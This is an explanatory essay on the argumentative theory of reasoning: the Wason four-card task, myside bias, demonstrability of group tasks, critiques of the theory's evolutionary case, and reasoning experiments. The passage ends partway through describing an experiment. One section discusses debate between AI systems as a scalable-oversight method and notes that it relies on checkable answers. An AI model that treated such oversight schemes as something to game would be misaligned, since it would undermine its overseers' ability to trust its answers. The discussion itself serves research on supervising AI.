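# The argumentative theory of reasoning and whether argument improves moral judgment

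## What the argumentative theory claims and why it bears on moral debate

According to the argumentative theory of reasoning, people evolved the capacity to reason mainly because it let them produce arguments for one another and evaluate the arguments they heard. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber made this case in *Why do humans reason?* (2011). The older and more familiar view, which they trace back to Descartes and the ancient Greeks, is that reasoning serves the individual thinker by correcting hasty impressions and leading to better beliefs and decisions. If that were its main function, people should be fairly good at reasoning alone. Yet most people fail some quite simple logic problems when working alone, then solve them after discussing them with a few others.

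### The four-card problem

The best-known problem of this kind is the Wason selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. An experimenter lays out four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The sides facing up show E, K, 4 and 7. The experimenter states the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four, without turning over any that you don't need?

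Most people pick the E alone, or the E and the 4. The right choice is the E and the 7. Only a card with a vowel on one side and an odd number on the other can break the rule, so you have to check whether the E has an odd number behind it and whether the 7 has a vowel. The rule seems to be about the 4, but the 4 can't break it, because the rule allows either a vowel or a consonant behind an even number. You can also leave the K alone, because the rule places no demand on consonants.

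Between 10 and 20 per cent of people solve the Wason selection task alone. When the psychologists Moshman and Geil had people discuss it in small groups in 1998, 70 to 80 per cent solved it. Trouche, Sander and Mercier call this contrast dramatic in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014). The groups had the same cards and rule as the individuals and no extra facts, but their members could hear each other's reasons. A person working alone can be very reluctant to change an answer. One of Wason's subjects, quoted in the magazine Nautilus, felt unhappy about the original choice but told him, "I would still choose the same ones".

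### Reasoning and inference

Mercier and Sperber use "reasoning" in a narrower sense than the everyday one, and much of the theory depends on that distinction. They start from inference, which is any process that uses information a person already has to produce something new, such as a belief, an expectation or a plan. Nearly all inference happens without the person noticing. In *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), Mercier gives the example of someone who sees a man with a square jaw and expects him to be aggressive. The observer forms this expectation, which may well be wrong, without ever thinking of the jaw as a reason for it.

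Reasoning is the special case in which a person reaches or judges a conclusion while attending to the reasons for it. Suppose Sarah plans to take subway line A and Martin tells her that line A wasn't working this morning. She is now aware of a reason to take line B and can ask whether it is a good one, since line A may be running again by now. Mercier and Sperber call beliefs held with this awareness of reasons "reflective" and beliefs held without it "intuitive". A reflective belief need not rest on much of an argument. For example, a patient's belief is reflective if she is aware that she holds it because she trusts the doctor who told her.

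Mercier and Sperber argue that the judgment that a reason is a good one is itself an intuition. They illustrate this with Descartes's "I think therefore I am". Almost anyone who considers it feels at once that the premise supports the conclusion, though philosophers still argue over why. A longer argument is a series of such steps, and each has to strike the listener as sound. This account differs from dual-process theory, held by many psychologists, in which the mind has a quick unconscious system and a slow careful one that checks its work. Mercier's 2025 entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science instead describes reasoning as one more fast and largely unconscious mechanism, which finds and evaluates reasons in a social setting.

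If every argument ultimately depends on the listener's sense that one thing supports another, then argument can only work between people who share enough of that sense. With the four cards, nearly everyone shares it once somebody points to the 7 and asks what would happen if there were a vowel on the back. It is much less clear whether people share as much of it when they argue about what is right.

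### What the theory claims, and myside bias

The theory holds that reasoning is a mechanism that deals with reasons and that its main function is arguing. "Function" here has its biological sense, the effect of a trait that explains why the trait evolved and lasted. Arguments let a speaker convince a listener who would not take a message on trust, and they let the listener accept useful information they would otherwise reject. One can doubt this evolutionary history while accepting much of the psychology. Mercier and Sperber allow that reasoning has other uses and claim only that it is best suited to arguing. Mercier now also calls the view the interactionist theory, and includes justifying oneself to others among the functions of reason.

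Mercier's running example is a couple choosing an apartment. Sarah wants the one in Soho and Martin wants the one in Brooklyn. If Martin just says "Brooklyn", Sarah has little reason to give way, so he adds that the rent is lower and his commute would be shorter. Sarah answers that her commute would be longer and that the Soho apartment is bigger. Martin replies that she goes in to work only twice a week, while he goes every weekday.

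Neither of them volunteers a point for the other side. This is myside bias, the tendency to look for reasons that support one's own view or undermine an opponent's. Psychologists often call it confirmation bias, and most accounts treat it simply as a defect. Mercier and Sperber would expect this bias in a mechanism for producing arguments, since Martin would be unlikely to persuade Sarah by listing the attractions of Soho. "Myside" is the better name because people favour their own ideas, not just any idea they are considering.

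Mercier and Sperber also distinguish myside bias from simply trusting a belief. A man who remembers putting his keys in his trousers looks there without considering his jacket. He trusts his memory, which is usually sensible, so he doesn't look for evidence against his belief. But he isn't defending the belief or looking for reasons at all. Myside bias begins when people look for reasons, whether they are facing an opponent or only imagining that they will have to defend themselves later.

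Mercier adds that people are lazy when they produce arguments. Martin could have answered Sarah's objection about her commute in advance, but she might have raised many others, and it takes less effort to wait and see which one she raises. Listeners are supposed to be both demanding and objective. Sarah doesn't want a poor argument to sway her, but she also stands to lose if she ignores a good one, even from someone she disagrees with. Mercier calls this a fundamental asymmetry between producing and evaluating arguments, and most of the theory's practical implications depend on it. Two people who disagree can each be one-sided and still do well together, because each checks what the other says. One person alone, or a group of people who already agree, produces plenty of arguments but does very little to check them.

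Mercier says this holds only if the people talking share some interest, even if it is just in getting the answer right. Sarah and Martin share one because they are both going to live in the apartment. Two people who only want to win have less reason to listen to each other.

### When can a right answer be shown to be right?

The apartment choice differs from the card problem because nobody can prove that Brooklyn is better, whereas someone who has understood the cards can prove the answer to everyone else at the table. The social psychologist Patrick Laughlin built a classification of group tasks around this difference. Intellective tasks, such as a simple algebra problem, are at one end of his continuum. Laughlin and Ellis defined them in 1986 as having "a demonstrably correct answer within a verbal or mathematical conceptual system". Judgmental tasks are at the other end. These are questions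 of value, taste or opinion with no answer that anyone can show to be correct. A jury awarding the prize at an art show, for example, may consider technical difficulty, originality or emotional force, and it must decide how much each counts. The jury therefore settles what "best" will mean, whereas the answer to an algebra problem is already fixed.

A task's place on the continuum depends on its demonstrability, meaning how far someone who has the right answer can prove it to those who don't. Laughlin and Ellis gave four conditions for demonstrability.

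1. The members of the group agree on a system of concepts within which they can solve the problem.
2. They have enough information to solve it within that system.
3. The members who have not solved it know enough to recognise the right answer when another member shows it to them.
4. The member who has solved it has the ability, the motivation and the time to show it to the others.

The card problem can meet all of these conditions. Everyone in the group understands "if" well enough, and the cards and the rule supply all the facts they need. A person who chose the 4 can follow the point about the 7 once somebody explains it, which takes a sentence or two. The condition about the solver is the most likely to fail. Trouche and colleagues point out that a member who picked the right cards by luck, or for a bad reason, can hardly be expected to demonstrate why those cards are right.

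Many real questions lie between the two ends, and some contain elements of both. Scientists can show that a hypothesis conflicts with the data, which is an intellective task. When several hypotheses fit the data equally well, choosing between them is a matter of judgment until more data come in. The apartment question is also mixed. Sarah and Martin can look up the rents and time the journeys, but they have to use judgment to decide how much his five commutes should count against her two.

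Moral questions are often mixed in this way. Imagine a hospital committee with one kidney and two patients who need it, one aged thirty who joined the waiting list last month and one aged sixty who has waited five years. Doctors can estimate how long the kidney would last in each patient, and anyone who gets the figures wrong can be corrected. A member who wants to count waiting time in this case, but refused to count it in the last one, has to explain the difference. Even after the committee has resolved all of this, one member may still think the kidney should go where it adds the most years of life, and another that it should go to the person who has waited longest. They lack an agreed system of concepts for settling the matter, and more information won't supply one. Each can understand the other's argument without recognising it as correct.

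None of this depends on whether moral questions have true answers, because demonstrability concerns what people can show one another. A philosopher can believe that one of the two members is right and still grant that this member cannot prove it to the other. Demonstrability also depends on what the members already believe. If everyone on the committee already believed that the kidney should go where it adds the most years, the question would come down to medical estimates and arithmetic, and would lie close to the intellective end. Their agreement would make the answer easy to demonstrate without showing that the principle was a good one.

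### Debate between AI systems

In computer science, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate between AI systems as a way for people to supervise AI on questions too hard for them to judge unaided. Two systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements, each for its own answer and against the other's, and a judge picks the winner. Training rewards each system only for winning, and the scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes consultancy as a single system arguing for one answer and responding to the judge's questions.

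*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) says debate is now the leading proposal for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Debate clearly resembles the argumentative theory, with its one-sided advocates and demanding listener. But Sarah and Martin both argue and listen, and either may be persuaded, whereas in the game that Irving and colleagues describe, only the judge is there to learn. A debater that switches to a new line of argument has admitted defeat, a rule the researchers grant would be unnatural in a human discussion. The debaters also lack the kind of common interest that Mercier thinks dialogue needs.

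The theory behind AI debate also relies heavily on answers that can be checked. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) observes that research in this area generally assumes problems with some way to certify that the AI system's solution is correct. Such problems are close to the intellective end of Laughlin's continuum. Irving and colleagues do illustrate their game with a question that looks like a matter of taste, where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. But after the opening proposals the debaters argue only about facts, and the example assumes a judge who can already rank the destinations. The judge learns from the debate which destinations are available, but the judge's preferences don't change.

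Moral reflection, meaning thought about what is right or good with a readiness to revise one's view for good reasons, often concerns the ranking itself. The argumentative theory gives some reason to hope that argument helps here too. Mercier and Sperber put no limit on the subjects people can reason about, and they cite the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt for a very similar view of moral reasoning. If discussion works because people who disagree expose each other's weak reasons, some of the benefit should remain on questions where nobody can prove the answer. But if it works because someone in the group can demonstrate the answer, there may be little benefit on such questions, and the most fluent arguer may have the advantage. Results from the card problem don't show which explanation is right, because a group arguing over it has both a disagreement and a provable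 answer.

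## The evolutionary argument that reasoning is for arguing

Mercier and Sperber also have an evolutionary reason, independent of the card problem, to expect argument to help. If reasoning evolved for arguing, it should work best in arguments, whatever they are about. Their case that reasoning evolved this way has several steps, and critics have attacked nearly all of them.

A trait can have more than one biological function. Human feet serve for both walking and running, but people set the whole sole on the ground, which suits walking better. Mercier and Sperber take this as strong evidence that walking is the main function of feet. They treat reasoning the same way, looking for features that would be puzzling in a tool for solitary thought but make sense in a tool for argument. They call these features signature effects.

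Mercier and Sperber think the older view, that reasoning improves the individual's own beliefs and decisions, does badly by this standard. Its defenders often say that reasoning corrects the mistakes of intuition, but reasoning also produces mistakes of its own, and people who reason about an intuitive conclusion tend to find justifications for it. Other defenders say that reasoning lets us deal with novelty and anticipate the future, which Mercier and Sperber think describes learning in general. They accept that reasoning sometimes corrects errors, but doubt that this occasional benefit explains why humans have such a demanding ability with its peculiar weaknesses.

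### Why people listen to one another

Communication lasts only if both senders and receivers gain by it. If listeners lose too often by believing what they hear, they stop listening, and then nobody has any reason to speak. Some animal signals avoid this problem because they are hard to fake. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a strong bird can carry, so it is good evidence of strength. A few human statements are also proved by being said aloud, such as "I am not mute", but most are not. For example, nothing about the sentence "there are deer across the river" shows whether there are any deer.

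Listeners therefore need epistemic vigilance, a set of checks on what others tell them, to avoid being misled. Mercier and Sperber describe two main checks. The first is trust calibration, adjusting trust to how competent and well-meaning the speaker seems. Three-year-olds already do this for competence in a rudimentary way, and the ability to distrust a malevolent informant develops in stages between the ages of three and six. The second is coherence checking. To understand a message, a listener has to relate it to what she already believes, and this can reveal a conflict between the two.

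Suppose a neighbour tells Ana that the mushrooms she has picked for years are poisonous. She could reject this, which protects her from a liar but may do her serious harm if he is right. If she trusted him completely, she would have to change her mind about either him or the mushrooms, and she would probably make whichever change disturbed her other beliefs less. But she hardly knows him. He could try to gain her trust by mentioning that he is a botanist. If he isn't one, he can still argue from things Ana already believes or will take on trust, perhaps that her cousin fell ill last autumn after eating some of the same mushrooms. He tries to show that accepting his conclusion fits these facts better than rejecting it.

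Both can gain from this. The neighbour gets across a message that Ana would not have accepted on his word alone, and Ana gets useful information that she would otherwise have rejected. She doesn't need to trust him much, because she can inspect the argument herself, though he may offer a bad one and hope she doesn't notice. Once listeners check for coherence, speakers benefit from producing arguments, which in turn makes it useful for listeners to judge arguments well. Mercier and Sperber suggest that in some cultures this leads to a kind of arms race, in which both sides become more sophisticated.

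They admit that there can hardly be any archaeological evidence that argument mattered in early human groups. As indirect evidence, they cite anthropologists' repeated observations of people arguing in small-scale traditional societies. They also think argument is especially good at settling disagreements in fairly equal groups, where presumably nobody can just give an order.

### Who gains from an argument?

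*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the 2011 article with twenty-four commentaries and a response. In one commentary, the cognitive scientist Jean-Louis Dessalles asked what speakers gain by arguing. If I correct your mistake, you benefit, and natural selection doesn't favor me for improving the group's knowledge. Dessalles thinks people argue to advertise how good they are at detecting lies and errors, which raises their standing.

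Mercier and Sperber replied that they had never appealed to the good of the group. A speaker argues for whatever it benefits her to have others believe, which is often the truth, for example when people are coordinating some action. They also rejected the idea that reasoning is for showing off, calling it "more like a crow's than a peacock's tail". People show off with almost everything, including running and fighting, but these impress others only because they are useful for something else. People's laziness in producing arguments also makes sense if they want to convince somebody, but not if they want to impress them.

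The psychologist Robert Sternberg objected that natural selection rewards being right. In his example, two people argue equally well about whether a threat, such as a bear, is nearby, and the one who is wrong dies. Being persuasive didn't help him, so Sternberg concluded that reasoning could hardly have evolved for argument. Mercier and Sperber answered that critics like Sternberg had considered only the speaker's half of the theory. Listeners also reason, to become better informed, and the theory would make no evolutionary sense if they couldn't tell a good argument from a bad one. In Sternberg's example, someone who could weigh the two arguments about the bear would have had a clear advantage.

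But John Opfer and Vladimir Sloutsky, also psychologists, argued that listeners aren't good enough at this. People who reason poorly often fail to distinguish valid from invalid arguments, so a valid argument may persuade them no better than an emotional appeal, which takes less effort to make. Opfer and Sloutsky also pointed to a study in which nearly all four- and five-year-olds failed to notice that two puppets had contradicted each other, although children can pick out a trustworthy source by three or four.

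Mercier and Sperber regard judging speakers as a separate and more basic check than judging arguments, so they agreed that children learn it first. They replied that emotional appeals work for speakers only as long as listeners give in to them, and that listeners who care about being well informed do better to resist. Mercier later cited an experiment in which three-year-olds already preferred a real reason to a circular one. This part of the evolutionary argument therefore depends on the psychological claim that people judge arguments reasonably well when it matters to them, which experiments can test directly.

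### Judging arguments by intuition

Mercier and Sperber propose that a specialised mechanism, like those for recognising faces and understanding speech, produces people's intuitions about whether a reason is good. People are aware of these intuitions but not of the process behind them.

If you ask why a premise supports a conclusion, I can add another premise to explain it, but you can then ask the same question about the longer argument. Eventually one of us has to see, without further explanation, that the conclusion follows.

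Mercier and Sperber argue that so specialised a mechanism can help with every subject people argue about because it deals only with the relation between reasons and conclusions, and the reasons themselves can be about anything. They call this virtual domain generality. They therefore expect people to be somewhat receptive to moral arguments while judging them by their own moral intuitions. So two careful listeners with different moral intuitions could hear the same argument and disagree about its strength without either making a logical mistake.

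In another commentary, Drew Khlentzos and Bruce Stevenson found a gap in this account. If people reach conclusions by intuition without knowing how, where do they get the ability to find arguments for them? Mercier and Sperber conceded that they were still working out how the mechanism operates.

Their book *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) describes reason as a "module", one specialised mechanism among many, and reviewers objected to the term. Chater and Oaksford (2018), in *The enigma is not entirely dispelled*, agree that reasoning is better seen as a type of intuition than as a separate system. But they ask in what sense it is a module, and how rationality within one person relates to rationality defined through the interaction between people. Dutilh Novaes (2018), in *The enduring enigma of reason*, also disputes the modular account, and questions whether reason must be an adaptation of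 individuals rather than of groups.

Sterelny (2018), in *Why reason?*, is more sympathetic to the evolutionary case but shares the doubts about modules. He describes a standard view in which individuals first became better at thinking and then began to reason in public, an order that Mercier and Sperber reverse.

Sperber and Mercier (2018), in *Why a modular approach to reason?*, replied that the usual objections apply to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's peculiar idea of a module, not to the versions that have proved useful in psychology and biology. Whoever is right, the argument from communication doesn't seem to need modules, because Ana would gain by judging her neighbour's argument well whether she used a dedicated mechanism or general intelligence.

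### Predictions, and what would refute the theory

Evolutionary explanations can easily become just-so stories, invented afterwards to fit whatever we already know. To avoid this, Mercier and Sperber derive predictions that researchers can test on people living now:

- People produce and judge arguments well in real arguments, and reason best in discussion with others.
- When they produce arguments, they show a strong myside bias.
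- When they think alone about an opinion they already hold, they mostly look for support for it, as if preparing to defend it.
- When they reason about a decision, they are drawn to the option that is easiest to justify, even if it isn't the best one.

Mercier and Sperber say that researchers should consider the theory falsified if these effects fail to appear, and even more so if the main features of reasoning turn out to match some other function. If people were bad at arguing, the theory would fail. The psychologist Darcia Narvaez complained that most of the evidence came from Western college students. Mercier and Sperber replied that finding a culture whose members were unwilling to argue or unable to reason would be fatal to the theory, but that they know of none. Illiterate people solve logical problems in suitable contexts, and Eastern intellectual history is as full of debate as Western,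 though they grant that richer data from outside the West would strengthen their case.

These predictions could prove the theory wrong. But Mercier and Sperber concede that most of their predictions also follow from other theories, which limits how much we can learn about evolution from a successful one. They claim that their theory explains the findings, above all myside bias, in a more principled way.

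They were also not the first to connect reasoning with argument. They cite the social psychologist Michael Billig, who saw thinking as a kind of inner debate, and the developmental psychologist Deanna Kuhn, who also studied thinking as a form of argument. Dessalles had already proposed an evolutionary origin for argument, and Gibbard had given a similar account of moral discussion.

### Is it useful to make others believe what you believe?

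In *What is the Function of Reasoning?* (2020), the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci doubts that the theory can explain myside bias, the finding it relies on most. He grants that a speaker would benefit from being able to make listeners believe whatever she wanted. But myside bias only helps her find support for what she already believes, true or false, and she would not necessarily gain from other people sharing her beliefs. If she persuades them that she knows where to find good food, they may help her gather more of it, or they may eat it before she gets there.

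Dogramaci presses the point by considering what evidence the two people might have. If they have the same evidence about tomorrow's weather and still disagree, the speaker gains nothing by persuading the listener, since everyone has the bias and she is as likely as he is to be the irrational one. If she has additional evidence and knows it, she should just tell him what it is, which requires no bias. If she has better evidence but doesn't know it, pushing her view would help, but someone who always pushes her view will also do so when her evidence is worse. Dogramaci allows that arguing might reveal which of them has the better evidence, but he thinks this benefit is too small to explain such a widespread bias.

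Mercier read a draft and replied that it is best for both people to start by assuming their own beliefs are true, and then let each listener's objective judgment sort the true beliefs from the false. Dogramaci was not convinced. He asks why two people who hold their ground should find the truth more efficiently than two who become less confident as soon as they discover they disagree.

*The Enigma of Reason* gives a fuller answer, based on division of labor. Two engineers, Ella and Dick, have to choose a design for a bridge they will build together. Ella prefers a suspension bridge and Dick a cantilever bridge. They could each research the pros and cons of both designs and then average their ratings. Or they could each make the case for one design and listen to the other's case. If it is easier to judge an argument than to find one, the second method takes less work, because each engineer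 has to find only half the arguments.

Dogramaci accepts that this avoids some duplication but doubts that it explains much. Bridges involve an unusual number of considerations, while the reasons relevant to everyday choices are rarely hard to find, and when people do miss them, the cause is usually myside bias itself. He thinks mathematics is a better example. If one mathematician spends her life trying to prove a famous conjecture and another spends his trying to refute it, each may find useful intermediate results that neither would have found by working on both at once. But proofs are unusually long chains of reasoning, and he isn't confident that the point extends to ordinary life.

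Ella and Dick could also have divided the work by tossing a coin. Myside bias divides it without any arrangement, but only because they already disagree. If both had preferred the suspension bridge, both would have looked for arguments for it, and nobody would have argued for the cantilever. The example is therefore good evidence that one-sided advocates can be useful to each other, but weaker evidence that natural selection favoured a bias towards one's own beliefs.

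One experimental result might narrow the gap that Dogramaci found. The psychologist Christopher Wolfe reported that students assigned a side to argue in an essay were just as one-sided when they disagreed with it as when they agreed. If people are biased towards whatever they are arguing for, then the bias does help speakers persuade others of what they want them to believe. But Mercier and Sperber discount this result because the students received arguments and didn't have to think of any themselves.

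Dogramaci also asks why evolution would have left people so poor at reasoning alone. Mercier and Sperber say that modern life has taken reasoning out of the social setting in which it evolved. Human eyes have a similar limit, responding only to a narrow band of light because the first eyes evolved under water, where that light travels best. We know that our distant ancestors lived in water, but nobody has shown that early humans had no occasion to think alone, and a hunter on his own would surely have benefited from doing so.

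The 2011 response contains part of an answer. In it, Mercier and Sperber say that intuition guides the vast majority of our actions and weighs costs and benefits without producing reasons. A lone hunter might have managed quite well by intuition. That would explain how people got by with weak solitary reasoning, but not why strong solitary reasoning wouldn't have served them even better.

### Justifying oneself to others

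In *The Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber gave reasoning a second social function, which is to justify oneself and evaluate other people's justifications. People who live and work together need to know what to expect of one another. Social scientists usually explain this by shared norms and the ability to infer what other people are thinking and feeling. Mercier and Sperber think that reasons connect the two. Someone who explains why she refused to lend her neighbour a tool presents her motives as acceptable by the group's standards. Others can use her explanation to decide whether to trust her and how to deal with her in future.

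They don't suppose that such explanations are accurate, since people often make up their reasons afterwards and choose them more to justify what they did or thought than to describe what actually moved them. *Why do we use reason to reach nonsensical conclusions* (2017), a New Humanist interview about the book, defines rationality in a similar way. In this narrower sense, reasons are rational if people can intuitively recognise them as good, and an opinion or action is rational if somebody can justify it with such reasons.

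Dogramaci finds this second function hard to understand. If people may have invented the motives they report, how can anyone use those reports to decide whom to trust? He adds that explaining reasoning by its effect on reputation is like saying that we sleep to rest. An evolutionary explanation must also explain how the effect helped people survive and have children.

The book suggests a reply to the first complaint, because Mercier and Sperber say that giving reasons expresses commitments. Suppose the woman says she refused because her neighbour had broken the last tool he borrowed. That may not have been her real motive, but she has now endorsed a rule in public, and the others can hold her to it when she breaks something herself. So they have learned something about what she will do, even if they still don't know why she refused.

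This function gives less reason for optimism about discussion than the first. A listener who wants to be well informed gains by finding out who is right, but a person protecting her reputation gains by satisfying the people around her, who may all share the same mistaken standard. Reason may have other social functions too. Karolina Prochownik suggests that it might help people decide whom to ally with, and Mercier and Sperber (2019) respond to her in *Replies to Critics*.

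### Other accounts of what reasoning is for

The main rival is still the view that reasoning serves individual thought, though its defenders have adapted it. The psychologist Jonathan Evans, who began developing dual-process theories in the 1970s, accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument. He thinks that people then began using it to imagine the consequences of their actions, a kind of change biologists call exaptation. For example, politicians have refrained from using nuclear weapons since 1945, presumably because they could foresee the consequences, which they could not have learned from past successes. Evans also points out that people with higher general intelligence do better on unfamiliar problems, whereas evolutionary psychologists tend to emphasise specialised abilities.

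Mercier and Sperber replied that it is unclear what reasoning, as opposed to abilities such as imagination and simulation, contributes to anticipating the future, and even less clear which features of reasoning, if any, evolved for that purpose. The disagreement is partly about words, since Mercier and Sperber reserve "reasoning" for thought that deals with reasons, while Evans uses it for much of deliberate thinking.

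In *The Function of Reason*, Sperber argues that the achievements of science, often cited as proof of what individual reasoning can do, come from many minds interacting over generations, and that some scientists were luckier than others in what they hit upon. Mercier and Sperber suggest that myside bias may even have helped Darwin by pushing him to look obsessively for support for natural selection. Darwin happened to be on the right track, but many others have defended wrong ideas just as stubbornly, and we hear much less about them.

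The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Kritika Yegnashankaran take an intermediate view, drawing on the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky. In their view, private reasoning is conversation that people have learned to have in their heads, but its function is to help them reach conclusions. This explains the success of groups at least as well as the argumentative theory does. People in these experiments change their minds through discussion, whereas one might expect them to defend their positions more skillfully if reasoning were for persuading.

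Mercier and Sperber reply that reasoning is also for evaluating arguments, which includes being persuaded by good ones. They add that automated reasoning programs typically work without any back-and-forth between two parties, so its presence in private human thought suggests that argument came first. Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran concede that their view has more trouble explaining myside bias, because someone who only wants to reach a sound conclusion has no good reason to prefer confirming evidence.

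The philosopher Andy Norman makes a related proposal in *Why We Reason*. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where he teaches, Norman expands on the argumentative theory by proposing that reason evolved to align people's mental states with the world and with one another's. In his account, giving and answering reasons allowed early humans to keep the shared outlook they needed to hunt together. This also fits the finding that people change their minds in discussion, since a group can reach a shared outlook no matter who had the idea first. It less obviously explains why each person starts out so one-sided.

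Keith Frankish, also a philosopher, thinks that even myside bias might be useful to an individual. People who keep changing their plans get little done, so it is often better to stick to a decent decision. A person may therefore store up arguments for what she has decided, so that she won't be tempted to revise it later. Mercier and Sperber answered that if weak resolve had been a serious problem, natural selection would presumably have strengthened resolve directly. This doesn't rule out Frankish's idea, because he agrees that reasoning first evolved for public argument and proposes only that people later found a private use for it.

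People's tendency to choose whatever is easiest to justify can also be explained in more than one way. In an experiment that Mercier and Sperber describe, people could choose a large cockroach-shaped chocolate or a much smaller heart-shaped one. Sixty-eight per cent chose the cockroach, although 54 per cent expected to enjoy the heart more. Mercier and Sperber conclude that people chose wrongly because disgust is hard to defend as a reason. Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran reply that where food is scarce, a person who picks the larger piece does better.

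Studies that vary whether people have to answer to others are more informative. The decision researchers Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb examined the decoy effect, in which an option becomes more popular when it appears next to a plainly worse one. The effect grew stronger when people had to justify their choice to others, but disappeared when the researchers prompted them to think about regret, which requires justifying the choice to oneself. One would expect this pattern if people look for reasons mainly with an audience in mind.

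Mercier and Sperber attribute group polarization, the shift of a like-minded group towards a more extreme view after discussion, to members giving one another supporting arguments that nobody examines. In a rival explanation, the psychologist David Pietraszewski argues that people also use agreement and disagreement to show whose side they are on, so who is speaking matters as much as what they say. Mercier and Sperber welcomed this and accepted that polarization may serve such a purpose, though they attribute it to a wider set of social abilities that interact with argument. The concession is significant for issues on which people's views signal their group membership, because an argument about them can succeed without anyone having judged it on its merits.

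Other theories can thus also explain the success of groups, polarization and the appeal of easily justified choices. The argumentative theory explains myside bias better than accounts in which reasoning simply aims at sound individual conclusions, though Dogramaci gives good reason to doubt that its explanation is complete. Mascarenhas (2019) argues that a theory of reasoning without this social element can meet all the challenges that Mercier and Sperber raise, and may become clearer by doing so.

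### Do the benefits of discussion depend on the evolutionary story?

Opfer and Sloutsky criticize the theory on the grounds that better reasoning in arguments would show that arguing helps people reason, not that reasoning exists to help people argue. Similarly, the fact that walking strengthens the foot doesn't show that the foot is designed for walking. Their criticism also means that the practical case for discussion can survive if the theory is wrong. Even if reasoning turned out to have evolved for planning, groups would still have solved the card problem far more often than individuals.

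Khlentzos and Stevenson explain why groups succeed without appealing to evolution. People in a group hear more hypotheses and more reasons for each, and they all want the correct solution. Mercier and Sperber replied that the same people, with the same goal, fail when they work alone, so wanting the correct answer can't be the whole explanation. That is true, but the additional hypotheses and reasons could still explain why groups do better. Someone who only wants to know whether to hold a discussion doesn't need to choose between the two accounts.

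Even if the evolutionary story were true, it wouldn't guarantee good discussions. Mercier and Sperber say that groups won't always make better decisions, because people also act strategically and try to save face. In their account, speakers argue for claims they benefit from having others believe, and listeners are protected only if they are able and willing to check those claims.

The evolutionary history matters more for questions researchers have not yet tested. Mercier and Sperber expect good arguments to win even when no answer can be proved, though the winning answer may not always be true. If people evolved an ability to judge arguments on any subject, this expectation has some support beyond the experiments on logic problems. But whether it is correct depends on how well people judge one another's arguments now, including when nobody has a proof. Experiments can test this without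 settling what early humans used reasoning for.

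## Experiments on people reasoning alone: making arguments and judging them

The argumentative theory depends on the asymmetry Mercier describes, in which people are biased and lazy when they produce arguments but demanding and objective when they evaluate someone else's. A woman who rejects every argument against her opinion is demanding but not objective, because being objective requires rejecting bad arguments more often than good ones. There is little doubt that people are demanding towards arguments they dislike, but it is much harder to establish whether they are also objective.

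### Making arguments

The psychologists David Perkins and Deanna Kuhn carried out the first systematic studies of how people make arguments. They gave people a question and a few minutes to think, then had them state and defend a view to an experimenter. In 1985 Perkins asked whether bringing back the military draft would give America much more influence over world events. In 1991 Kuhn asked what causes children to fail at school. People's arguments were shallow. They told plausible stories about causes instead of giving evidence, and they generally failed to anticipate objections or prepare replies.

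Mercier and Sperber think the set-up caused much of this. People had little evidence, and later studies found that those who had some preferred it to mere explanation. The experimenter never challenged them, so a shallow argument was good enough. In 1997 Kuhn and her colleagues found that people made better arguments about a topic after debating it. People can also find objections to someone else's claim quite easily. When Kuhn's team asked mock jurors for a verdict and then showed them a different one, nearly all could argue against the one they were shown.

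So the first two faults may be largely products of the interview, but the third is real, and it is the one the theory predicts. Dawson and colleagues isolated it well with a version of the four-card problem. They gave people rules in the form of stereotypes, saying that all members of some group had a certain good or bad trait. When the rule was unflattering, members of the group had a strong motive to disprove it, and more than 50 per cent of them chose the right cards, compared with under 20 per cent of people in every other condition. People evidently can look for the card that would disprove a rule, but mostly don't unless they want the rule to be false.

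### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball?

Most people answer 10 cents. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and x = 0.05. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

Only about 15 per cent of people working alone solve the bat-and-ball problem, according to *Natural born arguers*, an article on how to teach reasoning. The usual argument for the wrong answer is that 10 cents and a dollar make $1.10. That is true, but a bat at a dollar would cost only 90 cents more than the ball, not a dollar more. Myside bias explains why people look for an argument for 10 cents, but laziness is also needed to explain why they accept this one, since a single subtraction would show them the mistake.

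In the 2014 article on group reasoning, Trouche and colleagues tested whether people do better with someone else's argument. In their first experiment, 42 students in Paris answered the bat-and-ball problem and two others like it. After each answer, the student read one short printed argument by another participant and could then change the answer. The researchers took the arguments from recordings of ordinary people explaining their answers, half of them right and half wrong. One person argued for the right answer just by checking that prices of 5 cents and $1.05 fit both facts in the problem.

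Students who had given a wrong answer read an argument for the right one on 40 occasions and switched to the right answer on 18 of them (45 per cent). Students who had given the right answer read an argument for a wrong one on 35 occasions and never switched. The students who switched can't have been deferring to a confident speaker, because written arguments have no tone of voice and the researchers had chosen ones without phrases like "it's obvious".

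The 35 refusals are less impressive than they look, because a student who wrote 5 cents had very probably already thought of 10 cents and seen why it was wrong, so she learned nothing new from the argument for it. And on 22 of the 40 occasions, people stuck to a wrong answer after reading a sound argument that they could have checked in seconds.

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 215 people online and gave them a different puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to know, because they aren't told whether Linda is married.

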